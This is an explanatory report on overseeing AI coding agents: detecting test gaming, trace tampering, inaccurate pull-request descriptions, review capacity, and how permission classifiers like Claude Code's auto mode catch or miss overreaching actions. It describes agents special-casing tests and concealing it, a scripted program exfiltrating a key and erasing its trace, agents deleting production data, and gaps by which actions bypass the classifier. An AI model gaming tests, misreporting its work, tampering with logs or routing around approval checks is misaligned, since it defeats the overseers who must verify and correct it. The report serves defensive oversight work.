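How well such instructions work depends on the model and the task. The option to flag a task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on GPT-5. Ghosh, who works at a small company, used the company's own logging tool, tested the added sentences on only one model, and had just 60 tasks for each comparison. The added sentences didn't noticeably reduce honest passes, but a sample this small could have revealed only a large drop.

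A company can also restrict the agent's access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that special-cased them. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes a simple version of this restriction, in which software replaces the graded test files with the proper versions before grading, discarding any changes the agent made. A company can do the same and also keep a few tests hidden from the agent.

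Asking the agent what it did also helps. In Ghosh's main experiment, Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned it while working. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know, they named the special case every time. The request takes only one extra message, but it may work less well on a model that has learned to please its reviewers, so it should supplement the tests rather than replace them.

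### Traces and the agent's explanations

The trace can show how the agent reached its result, including whether it temporarily altered a test or ran a command that affected something outside the project. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on grading coding agents, points out that tests can check a code change but not whether the agent arrived at it legitimately. For example, the agent might have found the original developers' fix online and copied it, in which case the trace would show the download.

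The main drawback of a trace is its length. Few reviewers will read every action, so software has to pick out the unusual ones. A trace also misses effects that the agent's tools don't report. In one of Ghosh's runs, a counter in the operating system recorded a network attempt that didn't appear in any transcript.

An agent that can write to its own trace can also falsify it. Ghosh demonstrated this with a scripted program that read a secret key, sent it out and then deleted those steps from its trace. An automated checker found nothing in the altered trace, but a copy the program couldn't access still contained the evidence. In a separate trial, Sonnet 5.5 had the same opportunity in 40 runs and never altered its trace. Tampering therefore looks like a smaller risk than test gaming for now, but a deployer can easily prevent it by storing the trace where the agent can't write.

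An agent's explanation of its actions is weaker evidence than the trace. Studies that Ghosh cites found that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what drove its answer. A reviewer can still use an explanation as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes that it rounded half a cent up because the shop's pricing policy requires this, the reviewer can look up the policy and check the trace to see whether the agent opened it.

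### Descriptions and records of origin

Most reviewers start with the pull request's description, which the agent usually writes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent pull requests automatically and found that 1.7% had descriptions badly at odds with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true figure may be higher, because the scoring caught only 55% of the bad descriptions in a hand-labelled sample.

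They also classified 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45% of these, the agent claimed a change it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant changes. The omissions are probably more dangerous. A reviewer who looks for a claimed change will notice at once that it's missing. But if the description mentions only discount rounding and the code also raises the refund limit, the reviewer may never look for the second change.

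*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, the saved steps within a pull request, but worse at summarising the whole pull request. Descriptions help reviewers decide where to start reading, but reviewers should check the diff to see the full extent of the change.

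A record of origin shows who or what made a change. An author's name isn't enough, because common version-control software lets people enter any name. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature shows that the agent made the commit and nobody has tampered with it since. GitHub also lists the person who requested the work as co-author and links each commit to the log of the agent's session. These measures don't show that the code is correct, or that hostile text in a file didn't influence the agent.

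### How a pull request limits harm

A pull request collects these outputs and takes the change through a fixed series of steps. Copilot cloud agent is a good example because GitHub, which hosts code for many companies, publishes detailed rules for it.

1. The agent works on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code. Copilot's agent can write to only one branch, so its mistakes stay there.
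2. Automated checks run the project's tests and scan for security problems. By default, the project's own automated workflows wait until a person clicks to start them, because they may have access to passwords and the agent may have changed the workflow files.
3. Someone other than the author approves the change. Copilot's agent can't approve its own pull request. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required number.
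4. A person merges the change into the main code. Copilot's agent can't do this either.
5. If the change turns out to be wrong, the team can reverse it as a unit, without having to find every edited line by hand.

Without the third step, a developer could ask an agent for a change and then approve it without a second person seeing it. The step has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals, so an administrator has to turn that requirement on.

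The approver may no longer be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets Copilot's automated reviewer give an approval that counts towards a pull request's required approvals. The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. The announcement doesn't address whether Copilot may approve work by its own agent, so a company that wants an independent check should find out before turning the option on.

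A pull request controls only the changes that pass through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database acted directly on the live system, so a strict merge rule would not have stopped it. Reversing a merge restores the code but does not refund customers who have already overpaid.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Code can pass its tests without any cheating and still not be good enough to merge. In March, METR (2026) published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

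Maintainers don't always agree about good code. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's work, its corrected rate would be 50%. On average, the corrected merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores. Without the correction, the gap was about 35 points.

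The correction is reasonable but probably favors the agents slightly, because it accounts for good changes that the maintainers wrongly rejected but not for bad changes that they wrongly accepted. Other features of the study worked against the agents. Unlike typical human contributors, they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem.

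METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study, suggests such work is still useful. None of the 15 agent pull requests it reviewed was ready to merge, but METR estimated that fixing those that passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average. The original developers had taken about 1.3 hours per task.

The March study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports newer evidence from Cognition, the company behind Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and set the standards for merging. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark launched in June, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

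Tests can miss flaws in an agent's work, as one of Opus 4.8's failures shows. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings of several lines, the agent sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place.

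Claude Fable 5, released the day after the benchmark, scored 46.3% and 29.3% on the same two sets, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's own report on the model. Stronger models have come out since, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. They can't be compared directly with METR's results, because Cognition deliberately chose hard tasks and graded solutions against written criteria instead of asking maintainers to judge each one.

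Merge rates from everyday work aren't a reliable measure of an agent's performance either. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand and found the agent clearly at fault in only 36%. Another 31% failed for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible explanation. Of the 364 merged requests they examined, 15% had needed a reviewer's feedback or corrections. A company that wants to use its merge rate as evidence for giving an agent more autonomy should therefore record why people rejected or corrected each change.

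### A handover for a ten-minute decision

The shop's rounding fix shows what a good handover could contain. Suppose a customer gets 15% off a $9.90 item. The discount is $1.485, which shop policy rounds up to $1.49, so the customer should pay $8.41. The old code rounded the discount down and charged $8.42. The shop requires approval before releasing new checkout code, and it wants the reviewer to be able to decide in ten minutes. The time limits below are illustrative.

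| Item | What the reviewer receives | Where it comes from | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and summary | The $8.42 example, the cause, the fix, and a question: "Is this the right place to round?" | The agent | 1 |
| Code difference | One changed line of checkout code and one new test, with no unrelated edits | Version-control software | 3 |
| Test results | The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new; all older tests pass; a list of any tests changed, skipped or deleted | The project's own checks, run on the final version | 2 |
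| Independent examples | Five orders with correct totals, which the agent never saw | The finance team | 1 |
| Unusual actions | One package installed, with approval; no temporary edits to existing tests; a link to the full trace | Software that reads a trace the agent can't edit | 1 |
| Final report | Any special cases, shortcuts, doubts or things left unchecked | The agent, answering a fixed question | 1 |
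| Rollback | How to restore the old code, and how to find customers who would need refunds | The agent, checked by the developer | 1 |
| Origin | A valid signature, the requester's name and the model version | The code-hosting service and the agent's software | 0, checked automatically |

The summary ends with a question because reviewers respond better when they know what the author wants from them. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) studied 80,000 pull requests and found that, of the elements of a description, stating the desired kind of feedback best predicted acceptance and reviewer engagement. This is only a correlation, but the question takes seconds to write.

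FrontierCode also checks new tests by running them on the old code. A test that passes both before and after the fix hasn't detected the bug. Passing this check still doesn't prove that $8.41 is the right answer, so the finance team supplies the independent examples.

Suppose the agent had cheated by adding a line that returns $8.41 whenever the price is $9.90 and the discount is 15%. Its own test would fail on the old code and pass on the new, as required. But the finance team's other orders would still come out a cent too high, and the added line would be easy to spot in such a short diff. If Ghosh's results apply here, the agent would probably also admit the special case in its final report.

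Software should check that the handover is complete before a person opens it, and return it to the agent if anything is missing. If the reviewer still can't decide after ten minutes, they should send the change back to be split or explained better, or pass it to someone who has time for a longer review. The production data migration considered earlier would need that longer review from the start, as well as a rehearsal on a copy of the data.

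## Reviewing the work with people

Companies that adopt coding agents soon have far more changes to check and not many more people to check them, so reviewers may not have time even for a handover that takes ten minutes to check. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers at Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes about 80% of the merged code there, and people keep the final approval. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer at Meta grew by 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

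### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for coding tools and did not limit their use. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

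AI use probably doesn't explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted the tools with coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months, and attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. They can't tell how much of the rest came from AI. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
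| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

A silent approval is one without a written comment. The approver may have read every line or none. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

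The shares don't reflect the growth in total pull requests. For every 100 the company handled in early 2025, it handled 310 by April 2026. On that scale, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

Reviews with comments also became slower. Before volume rose sharply, 90% of the pull requests that received such a review were finished within about 63 hours of their first commit. The time it took to finish 90% of them peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Turnaround for all pull requests recovered mainly because a smaller share received reviews with comments. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead.

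Light review predates AI agents. Before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Why steady revert rates are weak evidence

Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because someone would have had to undo the agents' changes if the code had been plainly broken.

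However, a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A missing permission check may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and in the Endor Labs tests described earlier, agents' code often worked but failed security tests. Gradual decline in code quality doesn't trigger reverts either. If agents copy the same pricing rule into six files, each pull request can be fine by itself, and the problem appears a year later when someone updates only five of them. He and colleagues had no data on incidents or maintainability.

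Some of their other figures are less reassuring. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and their share of pull requests fell only because total pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold. The extra fixes may have dealt with old faults that developers finally had time for, or with new faults from AI-written code. He and his colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no records of the reported bugs.

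Running merged code again finds problems that revert counts miss. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 agent changes that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted and merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and covers only one kind of change.

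### What open-source records show

Open-source projects appear to review agents' work far less than this company did. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% were reviewed only by other agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

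Much of the gap comes from how the two studies count reviews. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they can't distinguish a silent approval from no review at all. By that rule, the company's human review rate in April 2026 would be about 21% instead of 68%. Other papers quote the 61.4% figure as the share without human review, but that share is 84%, because it also includes pull requests that only agents reviewed.

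The comparison also depends on which repositories are studied. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's, so maintainers there didn't neglect agents' work in particular. But they reviewed it differently. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's.

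Merge records can also understate human involvement. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined 54 merges that the logs attributed to automation. In 33 of them, a person had finished reviewing before the software merged the work. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may still have set up the automatic merge.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) measured how often merged pull requests needed fixing. They looked for fixes that edited the same files within 30 days, then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each one repaired the earlier change. They found that 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).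 About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent that wrote the original change.

The company study could easily have missed a difference of this size, so its data may not contradict this finding. It lacked file-level data, so it checked only whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks. Its published p-values imply a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, which is larger than the open-source gap of 1.3 points. The open-source agents also date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. The finding of more fixes deserves more weight because it comes from the more careful measurement, though that measurement also misses faults that take longer than a month to surface.

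### Who bears the cost

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common. The respondents volunteered, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the result fits the company data.

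Most respondents didn't object to AI authorship itself, but they wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. Rahman and colleagues call the lack of these "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the work that the contributor skipped. Newcomers may also be worse off. The paper cites an analysis of 294 repositories in which one-time contributors' merge rate fell 18% relative to its expected level as AI contributions grew.

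A company that employs both the developer who runs an agent and the colleague who reviews its work can shift some of the reviewing back to the developer. For example, it can require the developer to read a change before asking the colleague to review it.

### Planning what people will read

A team should first work out how many changes it can read closely in a day, then decide what to do with the rest. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review. Otherwise, people under pressure make that decision case by case, approving changes without saying that they haven't reviewed them.

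The estimate depends on what counts as a close review. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, asked two engineers at a financial software startup when their reviews had made a difference. Both described times when they had tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One had run a new test five times and seen it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed. Two people who report to Manji are weak evidence, but it is sensible advice that the time allowed for a close review should include running the code.

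Reviewers should spend this time on the riskiest changes first. They can use the earlier ratings for reversibility, reach, ease of checking and delay to set simple rules, such as always reading changes to payments, logins or data deletion. A high number of commits may be another warning sign. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same repository, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

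Meta goes further and uses a model to score every change by how likely it is to cause an incident. Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Changes from automated tools with a clean 60-day record can skip human review if they score among the safest 50%. The limit is the safest 20% for other automated tools and, by default, the safest 5% for changes written by people, which may still need human review afterwards. Code subject to financial-reporting rules can never skip human review, and an AI reviewer also has to approve most changes.

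The system has handled over 535,000 changes. They caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at one-third the rate. Meta picked these changes for their low risk, so the results don't show that skipping human review is safe in general. At the setting that flags 10% of changes, the other 90% would have an incident rate less than half the average however they were reviewed, but they would still include 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

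*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a risky change wrongly rated as safe could skip the review it needs, and suggests checking the routing decisions. Reviewers can do this by reading a random sample of the changes rated low-risk. Software should draw the sample, because people tend to pick short or familiar changes. Reviewers should read the sample before the merge, while they can still keep a fault out of the code.

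Some of the sampled work can also be used to test whether people understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors choose pieces of AI-assisted work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't explain a piece, work on it would stop until they could. The proposal is for leading AI companies, but a small team could ask one developer a week to explain a merged change to a colleague.

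Reviewers can read a change closely and still miss its faults, so the team also needs to measure how often they catch them. Someone outside the review rota can plant faults from past incidents in realistic pull requests and set the software to block those from merging. The reviewers should know that this happens, but not when. The results shouldn't count in anyone's performance rating, or people will hunt for the planted faults instead of reviewing normally. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured catch rate is probably a little high.

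Finally, the team should track silent approvals, including how long the reviewer had the change open and whether a person submitted the approval. At the startup in Manji's study, all 263 merges into the main code over two weeks in October met a rule requiring approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one an agent submitted through Manji's account. Manji, the technical lead, kept no record of which approvals reflected a personal decision.

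Giving agents their own accounts, and not counting approvals from those accounts, prevents this. Reviewers who want something fixed first also need to block the change. An engineer at the startup approved two changes on one condition, and both were merged even though it hadn't been met, because GitHub counts a conditional approval like any other.

### Reading 40 of 120 changes

Suppose the online shop has grown and its agents now propose 120 changes a day. Eight developers each set aside 100 minutes a day for review, and a close review takes 20 minutes on average, so together they can review 40 changes a day. The shop's rules mark 28 of the changes as high-risk. The developers review all of those, plus 11 that software draws at random from the other 92, and one change with a planted fault.

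Suppose also that six of the 120 changes contain a serious fault, that four of those six are high-risk, and that a close review catches 60% of faults. These numbers are illustrative, and the table leaves out faults that automated checks would catch.

| Changes | Number per day | Serious faults | Caught by people | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, read closely | 28 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary, drawn at random and read closely | 11 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
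| Ordinary, not read by a person | 81 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 120 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If the developers chose all 40 changes at random, they would catch only 1.2 faults a day, about half as many as under the plan. They could also skim all 120 changes at under seven minutes each, but this would match the plan only if they caught 42% of faults at that speed. They could test this by planting faults.

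Even under the better plan, more than half of the faults get through, and nearly half of those are in changes that someone read closely. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would stop about 0.8 more faults a day, compared with about 0.1 from reading another 11 ordinary changes. The shop should therefore improve its handovers and test data before it asks for more reviewing hours.

After 20 working days, the developers have caught 12 of 20 planted faults. That is 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. They have also found three serious faults in 220 randomly drawn changes. Allowing for faults they probably missed, about 2.3% of ordinary changes have a serious fault, which suggests 37 among the 1,620 changes that nobody read. Even if the catch rate is exactly 60%, the 95% range for that estimate is about 8 to 108. A month of sampling can show that the routing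 is badly wrong, but it can't measure the remaining risk precisely.

The individual faults are often more useful than the estimate. If two of the three involve discount codes, the shop should add discount codes to its high-risk list. This may put more than 28 changes a day on the list, but the shop shouldn't shrink the random sample to make room for the extra reviews, because the sample is the only check on the routing. Instead, once the high-risk queue exceeds a day's work, the software stops the agents from opening more high-risk changes. Meta similarly caps how many changes some automated tools can make in a day.

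The shop should record the 81 unread changes as merged on automated checks alone. If a developer clicks "approve" on each of them to satisfy a rule, the records will list 120 human reviews a day, and nobody will be able to tell which 39 were real. The shop should also track silent approvals among those 39. If they become more common and quicker while developers catch a smaller share of planted faults, the developers can't properly read 40 changes a day, and the shop should plan for 30.

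## Letting automated checks approve actions

An agent takes dozens of actions to produce each of the shop's 120 daily changes, and one of those actions could delete a database before there is a pull request to review. Permission prompts are meant to prevent this, but they work only if a person reads them. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer the option of having a second AI model approve or refuse the agent's actions instead.

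### Why people stop reading permission prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them isn't careless in itself. But someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) shows that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

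Prompts also give people little to judge. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, while a prompt often shows a single raw command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, among the approval methods in current products, these one-line prompts carry the least information and plans and code diffs carry the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

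People who tire of approval prompts often switch them off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

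Clearer and less frequent prompts may help, but only up to a point. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described every action in plain words.

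People who decided on each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest, nearly half. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly chose "ask me", and blocked only about 40%.

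Some of those approvals were probably sincere. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many would welcome. But an automated check that refers doubtful actions to a person is only as reliable as that person's answers.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model whose only job here is to allow or block each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design, and its documentation, *permission modes*, gives the current rules. An action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

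1. **Fixed rules.** The user or company can list commands that the agent may always run, must ask about or may never run. Auto mode suspends "always" rules that are broad enough to run any code, including the Python rules described above. Actions that only read files mostly go ahead.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These go ahead without a check, apart from edits to certain protected files, because developers can see and reverse them through version control.
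3. **The classifier's first stage.** Everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests, goes to a fast filter. It answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **The classifier's second stage.** If the filter says to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

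The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning or explanations, because persuasive ones could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because they might contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those files and pages and warns the agent about suspicious text.

The drawback is that if the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic tried showing the classifier everything, but it got worse at catching overreach. Also hiding the user's messages made the classifier miss less overreach, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

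By default, the classifier blocks production releases, mass deletion of cloud files and merging a pull request that no person has approved. A vague request doesn't count as permission, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting all of them. Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them. However, Claude Code shortens the history of long sessions and may drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

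When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the agent continues without running the blocked action.

### What the March tests found

An automated check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

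These percentages mean little without the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. As an illustration, suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

| Check | Dangerous actions let through (of 20) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,980) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 1.3 | 848 |
| Both stages | 3.4 | 40 |

The second stage prevents about 800 false alarms and lets through about two more dangerous actions. This is probably worthwhile for ordinary coding, since few people would keep using a check that blocked one action in twelve, but it would not be if a dangerous action that got through could delete a company's only copy of its data.

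Even with both stages, about 70% of blocks are false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how useful the check is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each session had, say, forty actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce at least one block in about 15% of sessions, even if no agent ever did anything dangerous.

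The miss rate is also uncertain because the test had only 52 cases. The true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, or two to six of the 20 dangerous actions. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every approval prompt carefully.

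### People against the classifier

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on many plans in August 2026, it published a direct comparison of auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

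Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

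| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Gaining that 0.6 percentage points would require people to answer every prompt again. If testers had caught the classifier's 116 misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

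The result applies to tired or hurried approval, and careful approval could do far better. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone looking after their own company's database would probably read more closely. People in Yan's study blocked more than half of the overreaching actions, but they saw at most 18 actions, described in plain language, and more than a third of those were overreaching. Anthropic also chose the commands and sells the product it was testing.

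The rise from 83% in March to 89% in August also doesn't show that the classifier has improved. The August commands were clearly dangerous, while those in March were real cases of an agent going too far, which are often harder to judge. The published results don't include a false-alarm rate for the August test, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these problems to explain. A company whose developers approve prompts all day would very likely be safer with the classifier. The company could then ask people to approve only the few actions that matter most, with enough information to make a real decision.

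### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

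These are shares of flagged sessions, however, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged. If they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then be slightly safer.

People also choose their mode to suit the work. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, however well people review it. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it adds little to the evidence from the experiment. Anthropic could make the comparison much more useful by publishing the rate of serious harm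 among all sessions, for similar kinds of work.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

Independent tests have been less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target, scale or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for a cleanup job, it often edited the underlying files instead, with the same effect.

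Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, and they don't think their figure contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has changed auto mode since that spring test. Users can improve the check simply by naming exactly what the agent may delete or change.

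Another weakness comes from judging a command by its text, which may not show what the command does. Developers often run "make clean" to delete temporary files, but each project defines the command in its own file, and that definition could also delete all the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command in the agent's sandbox to see what it does. Caper first takes a snapshot of the sandbox and turns the network off, then gives a second model a short report of what the command changed. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

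Researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks they wrote, in which a tool with an ordinary name secretly deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode's own classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing the classifier with Caper reduced this to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the safe versions. The difference was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks that didn't focus on hidden harm, at 14.8% with the classifier and 10% with Caper.

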